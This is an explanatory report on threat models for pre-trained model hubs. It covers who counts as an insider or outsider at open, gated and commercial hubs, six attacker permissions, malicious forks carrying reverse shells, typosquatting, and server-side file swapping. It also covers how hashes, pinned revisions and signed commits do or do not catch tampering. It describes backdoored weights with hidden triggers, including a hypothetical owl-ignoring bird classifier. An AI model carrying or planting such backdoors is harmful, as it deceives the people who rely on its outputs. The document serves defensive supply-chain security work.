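# Threat models for pre-trained model hubs: insiders, outsiders and model theft in open, gated and commercial repositories

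## Model hubs, model files and three ways of admitting contributions

A model hub is a website or service from which people download neural networks that somebody else has trained. The largest, Hugging Face, offers more than 3 million networks to about 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a long list of numbers. Training is the slow and costly process of adjusting those numbers until the network does well on a body of examples. Anyone with a copy of the weights can then run the network or train it further for their own purposes. A large model takes a great deal of computing to train, but copying it only requires downloading the finished file.

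This convenience also means that people build strangers' files into their products. A threat model for a hub describes who could abuse this, what permissions they start with, what those permissions let them change or take, and who would be harmed. The hub's rule for admitting contributions matters a lot because it determines who can change a model, and therefore who counts as an insider.

### Reusing a model

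A pre-trained model is a network that someone has already trained and that other people reuse, as it is or after further training. *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2022) describes four kinds of reuse. In transfer learning, an engineer keeps the layers that pick out useful features, replaces the final output layer, and trains the result on a new dataset. An engineer can also use the model to label raw data, then train another model on the labels. In knowledge distillation, a smaller "student" network learns to imitate the pre-trained one. In compression, the engineer shrinks the model itself by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantisation) or deleting weights that contribute little (pruning).

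In all four cases something of the original passes into a new model, which is why Jiang and colleagues speak of a supply chain. When they wrote, two of the most popular models on Hugging Face, the language models bert-base-uncased and gpt2, owed much of their use to fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on narrower data. Fine-tuning produces a fine-tuned derivative, a new set of weights that started from the old ones, often in a separate repository under a different publisher. If the original publisher later corrects a fault, the correction does not reach the derivative unless somebody repeats the fine-tuning from the corrected weights.

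Jiang and colleagues found that by 2022, the twenty most popular items on Hugging Face had monthly download rates comparable to those of the twenty most popular packages on npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python.

### What lies in a repository

Hubs keep models in repositories. A repository is a folder of files together with the history of every change to them, and for a language model it typically holds:

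- the weights, in one or more checkpoints (saved files of the learned numbers), which take up nearly all the space;
- a configuration file, which records the design of the network, such as how many layers it has and how wide they are;
- a tokenizer, which cuts text into short pieces and turns each piece into a number that the network can take in;
- sometimes Python code, for networks whose design the standard software does not already include;
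- a model card, the page on which the publisher describes the model, its training data, its measured accuracy and its intended use.

The files that accompany a model's weights also matter for security. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes tokenizers, loading scripts and adapters among the files that users download from hubs and that an attacker could alter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works alongside a larger base model, so a malicious one can change how the combination behaves without changing the base model itself. A different tokenizer can change how the network receives a dangerous phrase. Code in a repository can run when the model is loaded, before anyone has queried it.

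Not every repository follows this layout. The ONNX Model Zoo is a collection of models in the Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX) format, an open file format that many machine-learning programs can read. In the version of the zoo that ONNX ran on GitHub, each download contained a single model file and test data, which consisted of sample inputs and the outputs the model should give for them. If the model's outputs matched the expected ones, the user knew that the file worked properly on their machine. But a match could not rule out a malicious file, because the expected outputs came from the same place as the model.

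### Fetching, loading and pinning

Most people load models through a client library, a package on their own computer, and never open a repository by hand. Hugging Face's Transformers is one such library, and TensorFlow Hub and PyTorch Hub each have their own. The user writes a line of code with the model's name in it. The library looks up the name on the hub, downloads the files to a local folder (the cache), builds an empty network according to the configuration, fills in the weights, and loads the tokenizer if there is one. If the repository includes its own Python code and the library permits it, that code runs too.

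By default, the ONNX client library searches for the latest model with a matching name and caches it under a file name that includes a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The latest model is whichever one the repository's maintainers put there most recently, so the same name can return different files from one download to the next.

A revision is the state of a repository at one point in its history. Each recorded change, or commit, produces a new revision with its own identifier. For example, the computer-vision project OpenCV keeps a collection of models in a Hugging Face repository. That repository had 48 commits at the revision whose identifier begins 70423c2 and 165 at a later one beginning d4938df. A user who requests 70423c2 gets the files as they stood then, without the 117 later changes. Requesting an exact version by its identifier is called revision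 pinning. Jiang and colleagues report that Hugging Face's client libraries accept a commit identifier for pinning. Other hubs number their versions instead. TensorFlow (2023), the project behind Google's machine-learning framework, published a sample line of code that loads a bird-call classifier from an address ending in "versions/1".

Some hubs leave more work to the user. Jiang and colleagues found that the ONNX Model Zoo and another collection, called Model Zoo, distributed their models through GitHub repositories, and so relied on GitHub's security features and the user's skill in getting the model to run. Even the download could confuse a beginner, because copying the ONNX repository in the normal way fetched no models. The large files were stored separately and needed another command.

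### Who may read and who may write

Read access is permission to download files, and write access is permission to change them. Everyone has read access to a public repository. Write access belongs to the maintainers, the people the repository's owner trusts to change it.

Jiang and colleagues describe how Hugging Face assigns each repository to either one person's account or an organisation's shared account. An organisation gives each member one of three roles. Readers can see all its repositories, including private ones, but can change files only by opening a pull request, which someone with write access must accept. Writers can change files directly, and admins can also change the account's settings. At the time of the survey, these roles applied across the whole organisation, so a writer could change every repository it owned, and an intern given the role to correct one model card could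 also replace the weights of the company's best-known model.

This scheme does not cover the people who run the hub's servers. The hub operator controls the machines that store a repository's files, whatever the repository's settings.

### Three types of hub

To learn how hubs differ in practice, Jiang and colleagues searched Google for "machine learning model hub" and "deep learning model hub". They kept the results that matched their definition, had a website and had documentation they could read. They sorted the eight remaining hubs by how they admit contributions. An open hub accepts models from anyone. At a gated hub, staff must approve a model before it appears. A commercial hub publishes only models contributed by its own staff.

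| Hub | Type in 2022 | Models | Datasets | How users obtained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Open | 60,904 | 7,759 | Client library |
| TensorFlow Hub | Gated | 1,273 | 87 | Client library |
| Model Zoo | Gated | 1,211 | 0 | GitHub |
| PyTorch Hub | Gated | 48 | 0 | Client library |
| ONNX Model Zoo | Gated | 11 | 0 | GitHub |
| Modelhub | Gated | 6 | 0 | Client library |
| NVIDIA NGC | Commercial | 450 | 1 | Client library |
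| MATLAB Model Hub | Commercial | 60 | 0 | Client library |

Jiang and colleagues compare the split to phone apps, where Apple reviews what enters its store and Android is more open. Contributors to an open hub don't have to wait for review, which helps explain why Hugging Face alone held about 95% of all the models in the table. It also covered kinds of task, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), that most of the other hubs lacked.

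The counts for the small hubs, however, are only a rough guide. The table lists 11 models for the ONNX Model Zoo, but Chen, in *ONNX Model Zoo/Tutorials Sig Updates*, a presentation for the project's own working group, counted 40 kinds of model, or 168 models when each version of the format is counted separately. A more serious limitation is that Hugging Face was the only open hub the search found, so Jiang and colleagues' general statements about open hubs describe one company's site.

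### One model, three routes

Suppose that a university group has trained a small network to recognise birds by their calls and wants other people to use it.

To publish a model on Hugging Face, a member of the group opens an account, creates a repository and uploads the files. Hugging Face automatically scans uploads for malware, but nobody at the company has to approve the model or identify the group before the model becomes public. The group decides who has write access, and others can download the model but cannot overwrite it. When the group trains a better version, it can upload the new weights as another commit without having to announce a release. Anyone whose code requests the latest revision receives the new weights at the next download.

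At a gated hub, the group submits the model for staff to review. According to Jiang and colleagues, staff examine the model, but not the person who sent it, and accept or reject the repository based on whether the model meets the hub's criteria and fits its aims. For the ONNX Model Zoo, the group would first convert its network to the ONNX format and follow the written guidelines for contributors. The checks vary from hub to hub. In a plan for the zoo, ONNX proposed automated tests that would run each model on its accompanying data, rerun the script that reproduces it, and put it through MLAgility, a benchmarking tool from the chip company Groq.

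A gated hub may or may not require approval for updates, such as the second version of the bird model. According to Jiang and colleagues, TensorFlow Hub required approval and new documentation for each release. PyTorch Hub, which they also class as gated, handled versions by commit, much as Hugging Face does. A gated hub could therefore review a model carefully when it is first submitted but have no comparable check on later versions.

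Only staff can upload models to a commercial hub such as NVIDIA NGC, and each model must also meet the hub's criteria. A university group therefore cannot submit its model directly, but its work may still end up there, because staff at commercial hubs often extend or optimise existing models. Jiang and colleagues give MATLAB's hub as an example.

The three types of hub admit contributions differently, but Jiang and colleagues found that they all distribute models in similar ways. To a downloader, the line of code that loads a model looks the same whether or not staff have reviewed the files.

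### Two meanings of "gated"

Hubs also often use "gated" to describe a model whose publisher requires people to apply before downloading it, for instance by accepting a licence or explaining what they want it for. Calling such a model "access-restricted" avoids confusion and leaves "gated" for hubs that review what contributors send in.

The two controls are independent of each other. Take the bird-call network again, and beside it a network that a clinic has trained to read medical scans and would rather not hand to everyone. Either of them could go to an open hub or to a gated one:

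| | Anyone may download | The publisher approves each downloader |
|---|---|---|
| **No review before publishing** | The university group uploads the bird model to an open hub and leaves it free to all | The clinic uploads the scan model to the same open hub and makes people apply for it |
| **Staff review before publishing** | A gated hub checks the bird model, accepts it and lets anyone download it | A gated hub checks the scan model and accepts it, and the clinic still decides who gets a copy |

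The top right cell is the most likely to mislead. A user who applies for the clinic's model and is approved two days later may well feel that he has dealt with a careful institution. It was careful in checking him, but no one at the hub has looked at the file. In the bottom left cell, staff have checked the file, but anyone can copy it.

Jiang and colleagues do not always distinguish limits on contributing models from limits on using them. They define gated hubs by the limit on contributions, but they also write that gated and commercial hubs make models less available to potential users and restrict access to "a trusted set of users". They are arguing there that malicious changes become less likely, and a limit on contributions is enough to achieve that. A gated hub can still let anyone download its models, as the ONNX Model Zoo did through a download button on each model's GitHub page.

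### Where the surveyed hubs stand in late 2026

Hugging Face has grown from 60,904 models at the time of the survey to more than 3 million, along with 500,000 datasets and a million applications, according to the figures Huang gave on 3 September 2026 when he announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. The purchase has not closed. In late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that on 4 December the companies were still aiming to close in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval. TensorFlow Hub is no longer a separate site. Its links have redirected to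 Kaggle Models, part of Google's data-science platform Kaggle, since 15 November 2023. Google's *TensorFlow Hub is moving to Kaggle Models* gives the day, and the project's own notice, reproduced by the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms, gives the year. The ONNX Model Zoo has put models on Hugging Face, where its *legacy_models* repository holds 580 gigabytes of them. The classification of the other five hubs dates from 2022, and their rules may have changed since.

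The largest gated hub in the survey and one of the smaller ones now have models on platforms with different admission rules. On Hugging Face, anyone with write access to the ONNX repository can replace a file without review by the hub's staff. The repository lists one contributor for all 2,337 commits. The ONNX project's maintainers may well continue to check models before uploading them, but they would do so by habit, whereas a gated hub requires the check before it admits a model.

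Kaggle Models is harder to classify. TensorFlow called it an "open model hub" in 2023, but at the time of the move, publishers had to email Google for early access, giving a Kaggle username, an organisation name and a link to a profile picture. They could then publish by following the documentation. If this requirement was a gate, it applied to publishers rather than to individual models. A gated hub in the 2022 scheme lets anyone submit a model, and its staff decide whether to admit it.

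## Who is an insider and who is an outsider at each type of hub

In computer security, an insider is an attacker whom an organisation already trusts with some kind of access, such as an employee, and an outsider starts without that trust. At a model hub, who counts as an insider depends on how the hub accepts contributions. Hugging Face lets any user publish a model, so being able to publish there doesn't show that the hub trusts the user. A gated hub has at least examined its contributors' submissions, and a commercial hub employs its contributors.

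### The attacker profiles of 2022

In their survey of eight hubs, Jiang and colleagues define two attacker profiles, insider and outsider, and who fits each one depends on the type of hub. An insider belongs to the organisation that runs the hub. At an open hub, this is a rogue employee or anyone else with access to the servers, who can alter the stored files directly. People who maintain model repositories at an open hub are outsiders, because they are ordinary users of the site. At gated and commercial hubs, maintainers are insiders, and outsiders have read access at most.

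| Role | Open hub | Gated hub | Commercial hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee or other person with access to the servers | Insider | Insider | Insider |
| Maintainer of a model repository | Outsider | Insider | Insider |
| Person with read access only | Outsider | Outsider | Outsider |

Jiang and colleagues write that an insider at any type of hub can manipulate data or alter a model's weights. Altered weights can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An outsider at an open hub can tamper with the models they maintain, or publish a model under a name easily mistaken for a better-known one (typosquatting). Jiang and colleagues list only theft for an outsider at a gated or commercial hub, who could use the weights they are allowed to read to rebuild the model or its data.

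The evidence is stronger for the open-hub column than for the other two. Jiang and colleagues examined Hugging Face's permissions and security features in some detail, but could not study the features of gated and commercial hubs because those hubs control access. The other two columns are therefore inferred from the hubs' admission rules, and nobody in the survey checked what a maintainer at NVIDIA NGC, for example, can change.

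### Trouble with the labels

Later in the same paper, Jiang and colleagues count how many repositories each Hugging Face maintainer had worked on, and write that maintainers' misbehaviour "can become an insider attack". But Hugging Face is an open hub, and the paper's own profiles classify its maintainers as outsiders.

Both uses of "insider" make sense. The maintainer of a popular language model is an outsider to Hugging Face the company, but the people who download the model rely on that maintainer much as a firm relies on its staff. The ambiguity makes it harder to plan a defence, because a warning about "insiders at an open hub" could refer to someone who can alter every file on the site or someone who can alter only one repository.

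The gated column has a similar problem, because Jiang and colleagues describe the insider as a maintainer who can edit both the model repositories and "the hub itself", which are very different permissions. The ONNX Model Zoo kept its models on GitHub, so its maintainers could replace a model file but did not control the machines that stored it.

The profiles also don't cover someone who submits a model to a gated hub. This person can do more than read, but can change the hub only if staff accept the submission. For example, PyTorch invited authors to submit models as pull requests, and its staff might ask for improvements or reject a low-quality model.

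According to PyTorch's *torch.hub*, an author publishes a model by adding a small Python file, hubconf.py, to a GitHub repository. An author who owns the repository can still change it after PyTorch's staff have approved the listing. The client library can also load a model from any public repository whose address the user supplies, listed or not, and it runs the loading code it finds there, as *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains. An author whom PyTorch turned down, or who never applied, could therefore still reach PyTorch users by persuading them to enter the address of an unlisted repository.

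Other researchers distinguish insiders from outsiders differently. *PublicCheck* (2022), a proposal for checking whether a model in service is still the one its developer supplied, uses "insider attacker" to mean a dishonest cloud company that runs the model for customers and may have no connection to a hub. *Atlas* (2025), a system for recording where models come from, assumes that a hub could be compromised either by malicious insiders or by outsiders who exploit a weak component. An outsider who controls the server can alter the same files as a rogue employee, so the distinction makes no difference to the person who downloads them. It still matters for prevention, because vetting staff does not fix software flaws.

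### Six permissions

It is more useful to describe attackers by what they can do than by who they are. Several recent threat models do this. *From Models to Services* (2026), which covers companies that run models for paying customers, defines six classes of adversary by their access, and one person can belong to several. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) classifies attackers by their position in a system, regardless of who they are. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who work together, formally describes an adversary by both role, such as model owner, data provider or client, and capabilities, which it lists separately.

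For model hubs, six permissions cover most of what matters:

- changing stored files, which requires control of the servers and can affect any repository on them;
- changing one established repository, whose users already know its name and may download the new files automatically;
- publishing a new repository, whose contents the attacker chooses freely but which nobody uses yet;
- proposing a change or a new model, which takes effect only if somebody else accepts it;
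- reading weights, which means being able to download and keep them;
- only sending queries, which means giving a model inputs and seeing its answers without ever receiving the file.

The next table places each role on this list. It gives only the strongest permissions, so it leaves out, for example, that a person who can publish at an open hub can also read its public models.

| Role | Open hub | Gated hub | Commercial hub |
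|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who controls the servers | Change stored files | Change stored files; for a hub that keeps its models on GitHub, GitHub's staff have this permission | Change stored files |
| Employee who admits models | No such role | Publish a new repository | Publish a new repository |
| Maintainer | Change one established repository; publish new ones | Change one established repository, at some hubs only with staff approval | Change one established repository, as a member of staff |
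| Author with no standing at the hub | Publish a new repository; propose changes to other people's | Propose a new model or a change | Read weights |
| Downloader | Read weights | Read weights | Read weights |
| User of a model that runs on someone else's servers | Only send queries | Only send queries | Only send queries |

The list runs roughly from most to least powerful, but someone who publishes a new model that becomes very popular may harm more people than the maintainer of an established model with a dozen users. An attacker can also combine permissions, for example by downloading a good model, altering it and publishing the result.

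"Maintainer" and "author with no standing" are roles in relation to a particular repository. At an open hub, the same person usually has both roles, since they have write access to their own models but not to anyone else's.

Hugging Face stores a proposed change (a pull request) in the target repository before anyone has accepted it, under a separate reference such as refs/pr/42, according to its *Pull requests and Discussions*. An ordinary copy of the repository leaves these files out, but anyone can fetch them by asking for the reference. An attacker who persuades a user to do so can therefore deliver files from a repository with a trusted name. Maintainers can turn pull requests off. GitHub also keeps a copied repository (a fork) and its original in shared storage, and GitHub warns in *About collaborative development models* that content uploaded to a fork is accessible from the original.

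A pull request can contain weights as well as text. Hugging Face's *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* gives the example of a user who offers a TensorFlow version of a model's weights. A maintainer can read a correction to a model card in a minute but can't judge several gigabytes of weights by reading them, so accepting them mostly means trusting the person who offered them.

Some publishers require users to apply for access before they can read a model's weights. Hugging Face's *Organizations* describes access restriction as a way to track who uses a model, for licensing or privacy reasons. Once approved, an applicant has the same file as any other downloader and can copy it as easily. Other publishers never release the weights and let people use the model only through a web page or a programming interface. These users have the least access, and anyone trying to reproduce the model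 must work from its answers.

### Creators, platform maintainers and consumers

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) divides the people around a hub differently. It covers models that come with their own Python code on five platforms: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub.

The threat model has three parties: model creators, who publish models; platform maintainers, who run the site; and model consumers, who download and use the models. Consumers trust the platform's default settings and may ignore a warning if a model has many downloads. Platform maintainers trust creators to publish safely, while creators expect the platform to verify files and isolate dangerous code. A malicious file could get past all three if each assumes that another has checked it.

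Siddiq and colleagues assume that an attacker has an account and can upload models or modify existing repositories. They name two types of adversary, the malicious developer, who uploads harmful code on purpose, and the "compromised maintainer", whose stolen password or access token an attacker uses to publish under a respected name. They add that careless contributors can also create openings, for instance by leaving credentials in their code.

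"Maintainer" means different things in these two lists. A platform maintainer works for the hub operator, but a compromised maintainer has an account with write access to a model repository. Under the 2022 profiles, the platform maintainer at an open hub would be an insider and the repository maintainer an outsider. A reader who missed the difference might think a Hugging Face employee had turned malicious when someone had only stolen a researcher's password.

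The threat model includes three scenarios, and each needs different permissions.

In a malicious fork, the attacker downloads a harmless model, adds a harmful program to its custom code and uploads the result as an improved or compatible version. The program might be a reverse shell, which gives the attacker a remote command line on the victim's machine. Anyone with an account at an open hub can do this, because it only requires reading one repository and publishing another. It is harder to get people to choose the copy over the original and allow its code to run.

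An attacker who compromises a trusted account skips that step. The account can already change an established repository, so the harmful code arrives under a name that users know. Siddiq and colleagues expect more users to permit the code in this case because of the account's reputation, verified badge and download count.

In the remaining scenario, an attacker tampers with a model file on its way to the user by intercepting a download, compromising a mirror site or replacing a file in a cache. The original repository remains clean. If the altered file ends up in the user's local cache, its code can run each time the model loads, even without an internet connection. An attacker who can reach the connection or the cache needs none of the six permissions from the original hub, so this scenario applies to open, gated and commercial hubs. *Sentry* (2025), a proposal for authenticating model files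 just before use, covers similar attacks, as well as tampering between the publisher and the hub, before the file reaches any reviewer.

Siddiq and colleagues apply one threat model to all five platforms, although Hugging Face admits any model and the 2022 survey classed PyTorch Hub as gated. They don't list a rogue hub employee among their adversaries. That is reasonable for a study of code that contributors upload, but it means their scenarios can't replace the 2022 insider profile.

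Other studies of malicious code on hubs also assume that the attacker starts as a stranger with an account. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) assume that attackers begin with a hub's public pages and upload tools, and may then gain the trust attached to someone else's name, for example by using a leaked access token. The attacker in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) can publish models and test them beforehand against the kinds of scanner hubs use, but at first has no access to the victim's machine and must wait for somebody to load the file.

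### An earlier alternative: STRIDE

A threat model can also start with what might go wrong and identify the attacker later. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) did this for Hugging Face in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, using a Microsoft method called STRIDE. The name stands for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorized permissions).

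In this method, analysts first draw a diagram of how data moves through the system and mark the trust boundaries, where data passes from one party's control to another's. They then go through the possible threats at each boundary. Two researchers read Hugging Face's public documentation, drew the diagram and checked it by creating and using models on the site. They settled on one main boundary, between everything users control and everything Hugging Face controls.

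They then looked at how widely people used the site's protections, partly with a snapshot of 63,182 model repositories from August 2022:

| Protection | Threats it addresses | What Jiang and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying that an organisation controls its web domain | Spoofing | 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.19%) had done so |
| Signing commits with a cryptographic key | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation | 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%) had signed commits |
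| User roles within an organisation | Elevation of privilege | A member with the write role could modify every model the organisation owned |

These figures are four years old, and adoption may have risen since. They are useful here mainly as evidence that a protection can exist without helping most users, since a missing signature is no reason for suspicion if almost nobody signs commits.

STRIDE can be applied without settling who counts as an insider, but a single boundary is too coarse to tell many attackers apart. The maintainer of a famous model, a stranger with a new account and a person who only downloads are all on the users' side. Even the finding about user roles concerns colleagues on that side. A user with a write role who changes another team's model has not really elevated any privilege, because the organisation gave her that permission as part of a role that was too broad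 for her job.

Jiang and colleagues also left out information disclosure and denial of service because they had only public documentation to work from. Information disclosure would include stealing a model or recovering its training data. The 2022 profiles are less systematic, but they include a thief with read access.

Hugging Face now offers narrower roles. Its *Access control in organizations* describes a contributor role, whose holder can create repositories and change only the ones they created. The intern who came to correct a model card would no longer need permission to replace the company's best-known weights. The intern could still publish a new model under the company's name, which is far more useful to an attacker than publishing one from an unknown account.

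Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* explains how administrators of organisations on paid Team and Enterprise plans can collect repositories into groups and give each member a separate role in each group. A speech team can then have write access to only the speech models. But this depends on how the organisation sets up its groups. One option automatically adds all members of the organisation to a group with a role the administrator selects. If that role is "write", they can all change every model in the group.

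### The same engineer at three hubs

Suppose a property developer has paid an engineer in the university group from earlier to tamper with its network for recognising birds by their calls. He wants the network to miss a protected owl whenever a recording contains a certain faint tone, so that a wildlife survey will find no owls on his land. The engineer has trained altered weights that do this and otherwise work normally, and now she needs other people to use them.

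At an open hub, an attacker who maintains a group's repository can upload altered weights as a new commit. Users who haven't pinned an earlier revision get the altered network at their next download. If the group finds out and removes her write access, she can still publish the altered network from her own account and present it as an improvement. She could also submit it to the group as a pull request, though they would be unlikely to accept it. Under the 2022 profiles, she is an outsider throughout, even though she starts with direct control of the model that people trust.

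At a gated hub, an attacker becomes an insider once she maintains an accepted model. If each release needs approval, as at TensorFlow Hub in 2022, she still has to get an altered version past the staff, so she has less freedom as an insider than she would have with the same file as an outsider at an open hub. If the hub handles versions by commit, as PyTorch Hub did, she may be able to replace the network as easily as on an open hub. Without write access to an accepted model, she would have to submit the altered network as a new one.

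A commercial hub won't accept the engineer's upload because she isn't on its staff. She can download its models, and perhaps steal from them, but she can't change them. However, a member of staff with write access might adapt the bird network from the university group's public repository and unknowingly bring her maliciously altered weights into the hub.

An employee of a commercial hub can contribute models that meet the hub's criteria. Some employees may also be able to alter other people's models or the files on the hub's servers, depending on their jobs. Jiang and colleagues could not see how commercial hubs divide those permissions among their staff.

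One person can be an insider at one hub and an outsider at another. Nvidia runs NGC, which the survey classed as commercial. In *It's Official*, Lilly (2026) reports that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said the company is also the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face. An Nvidia engineer who maintains models on both sites is an insider on NGC and an outsider on Hugging Face. If Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face goes through, her employer will own both hubs, but she will still be able to change only her own repositories on Hugging Face unless someone gives her server access.

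## Attackers who control the hub's servers

A maintainer changes a model by making a commit, which then appears in the repository's history. The hub's servers store the files, select which file to send to each user, and generate the page that displays the commits. An attacker who controls the servers, whether she works for the hub operator or has broken in, can interfere with any of these functions without logging in as a maintainer.

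### What server access makes possible

Hugging Face keeps models in Git repositories. Git is a version-control system designed for source code, and it handles files of many gigabytes badly. The history therefore usually contains only a small pointer to each weights file, with a hash of the file's contents, and the weights are stored elsewhere. When a maintainer uploads new weights, the pointer changes too, and the change appears as a commit. An attacker with access to the storage can overwrite the weights without changing the pointer, so the commit history doesn't show the change.

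She can also send different files to different people. The property developer from earlier, who wants a wildlife survey to miss the owls on his land, could bribe a hub employee instead of the university engineer. The employee would set the servers to send the altered bird network to the survey company's account and the real one to everyone else, including the university group. A maintainer can't do this, because the hub is supposed to give the same files to everyone who asks for the same revision. Once the survey company had its copy, the employee could undo the change, and an investigator who downloaded the model a week later would find nothing wrong.

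A maintainer can alter only the repositories she can write to, but an attacker who controls the hub's servers could use a short program to alter the thousand most popular models overnight. The attacker might not need to change the stored copies, because the server software could alter each file as a user downloads it.

Users cannot reliably detect a replaced model by checking its accuracy. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues tried to compare the performance of 239 Hugging Face models with their claimed accuracy. Only 148 had claims they could check, and they failed to reproduce many of those. Some results were off by more than 5%, even for models from major technology companies. Accuracy below the claimed figure is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and an attacker who alters weights carefully may not lower the accuracy at all.

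### Checking a file against its hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256 mixes the file's 64-byte blocks, one after another, into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the file gives a completely different one.

To keep the example small, suppose that the bird network's weights file contains only the five letters "hello". Its SHA-256 hash is:

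`2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824`

An attacker changes the file to "Hello". Only one bit is different, but the hash is now:

`185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969`

To get past a hash check, the attacker would need an altered file with the same hash as the original. Nobody has published a practical way to find one, and trying files at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

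A university group computes its model's hash, which begins 2cf24dba, before uploading the model and puts the hash on the model's page. A user downloads the file, computes its hash and compares the two. If an attacker has replaced only the weights, the user gets a different hash, beginning 185f8db3, and knows that something is wrong. But the page also comes from the hub's servers, so an attacker who controls them can put 185f8db3 on the page, and the hashes will match.

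To check a download, the user needs a reference that the attacker can't change, such as a hash they recorded when they first downloaded the model. The hash can reveal changes in later downloads, but not whether the first file was already bad.

A digital signature avoids that problem. The group keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but making a new signature requires the private key, which the hub never has. The attacker can still sign her altered file with her own key. To catch this, the user has to get the group's public key from somewhere other than the hub, such as the university's website.

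| What the attacker replaced | Hash on the hub's page | Hash the user recorded earlier | Signature, checked with a public key from the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Fails |
| The weights and the published hash | Matches | Doesn't match | Fails |
| The weights, the published hash and the signature | Matches | Doesn't match | Fails |
| The weights and the published hash, before the user's first download | Matches | Matches | Fails |

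A valid signature doesn't show that a file is the newest version. If a group finds a fault in its model and uploads a corrected version, an attacker who controls the servers can keep sending users the old version with its original signature, which is still valid. Users would have to learn about the correction from a source other than the hub.

Jiang and colleagues wrote that many open hubs did not properly check that the file a user downloads is the one the publisher uploaded, though Hugging Face was the only open hub they studied. A hub can detect a failing disk or a careless intruder by comparing its files with its own records, but an employee who can edit both can make an altered file pass that check. Users are protected against this when their own computers compare the downloaded file with a value from outside the hub.

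### What a pinned revision and a signed commit prove

Git computes a commit's identifier by hashing the repository's files (or, for large files, their pointers) together with the commit message, the date and the previous commit's identifier. Changing a file in an old commit would therefore change the identifier of that commit and of every later one. A user who has pinned a revision has, in effect, recorded a hash of the whole repository.

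Pinning a model to a commit identifier protects a user against an attacker who controls the server only if the user's software recomputes the hashes after the download. This check proves that the files are the ones the identifier referred to when the user recorded it. Without it, the software accepts whatever the hub returns for that identifier. Even with the check, pinning doesn't show who made the commit or whether the files were sound to begin with. The user should also record the full identifier, because web pages often shorten it to seven characters, which leaves about 268 million possible values, few enough for a computer to search for a match.

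A maintainer can sign a commit with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key made the commit. Jiang and colleagues suggest pinning a revision that has a verified signature.

The signature on a Git commit covers the complete state of the repository, so a user can confirm that no file has changed since the maintainer signed. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, write that a signature on Hugging Face guarantees only the changes in that commit. This is narrower than what Git signs, but the maintainer may have examined only the file she changed. They also write that signed and unsigned commits can alternate in one repository. If a maintainer corrects a spelling mistake in the model card and signs the commit, her signature also covers the weights that a colleague uploaded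 unsigned the week before, even if she never examined them.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard for signing the finished model instead of its history. The publisher hashes each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes, so a user can check a copy from any source, including a mirror or a USB stick.

When Schorlemmer and colleagues studied signed commits on Hugging Face, the hub stored its users' public keys but did not publish them, and its engineers declined to give the researchers access. To check a commit, a user could look for the "verified" mark on the website or try to get the key from the publisher. The mark comes from the hub's servers, so an attacker who controls them could display it beside any commit. The mark is still useful against a stranger who puts somebody else's name on a commit.

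Some software registries, such as npm, sign packages after publishers upload them. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that this is easier for publishers, but users can't detect a malicious change made while the registry was handling the package. Signing protects against an attacker who controls the hub only if the publisher signs before uploading.

### Why a signed model can still be harmful

A signature links a file to a key, so it is evidence of where the file came from (its provenance) but not of how the model behaves. The engineer whom the property developer paid could sign her altered bird network with her own key, and every check would succeed because she did publish it. The checks would also succeed if a thief signed a file with a copy of her key, or if she had unknowingly trained her network from weights that someone else had tampered with.

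A valid signature rules out the hub as the source of a fault. If a signed model turns out to ignore owls, the fault arose with the key holder or earlier, so an investigator can start by asking the key holder. Users can rely on the signature only about as much as they have reason to trust the signer.

### How many publishers sign

Very few publishers on Hugging Face signed their commits in 2023, the last year that Schorlemmer and colleagues measured. They looked at repositories with at least five commits and left out access-restricted models, because they could not accept the terms for thousands of models. Of 2.02 million commits, about 1,240 were signed, and Hugging Face's website marked only 296 of those signatures as valid.

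They made the same measurements for three registries of ordinary software:

| Registry | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Compulsory | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub (container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Discouraged from 2018, withdrawn in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
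| Hugging Face (models) | None | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Schorlemmer and colleagues could not find out why so many signatures on Hugging Face failed because they did not have the keys. On Maven Central and PyPI, almost all failures came from problems with public keys, such as keys that had expired or could not be found. Docker Hub's perfect score is partly due to its tool, which does not let publishers upload bad signatures.

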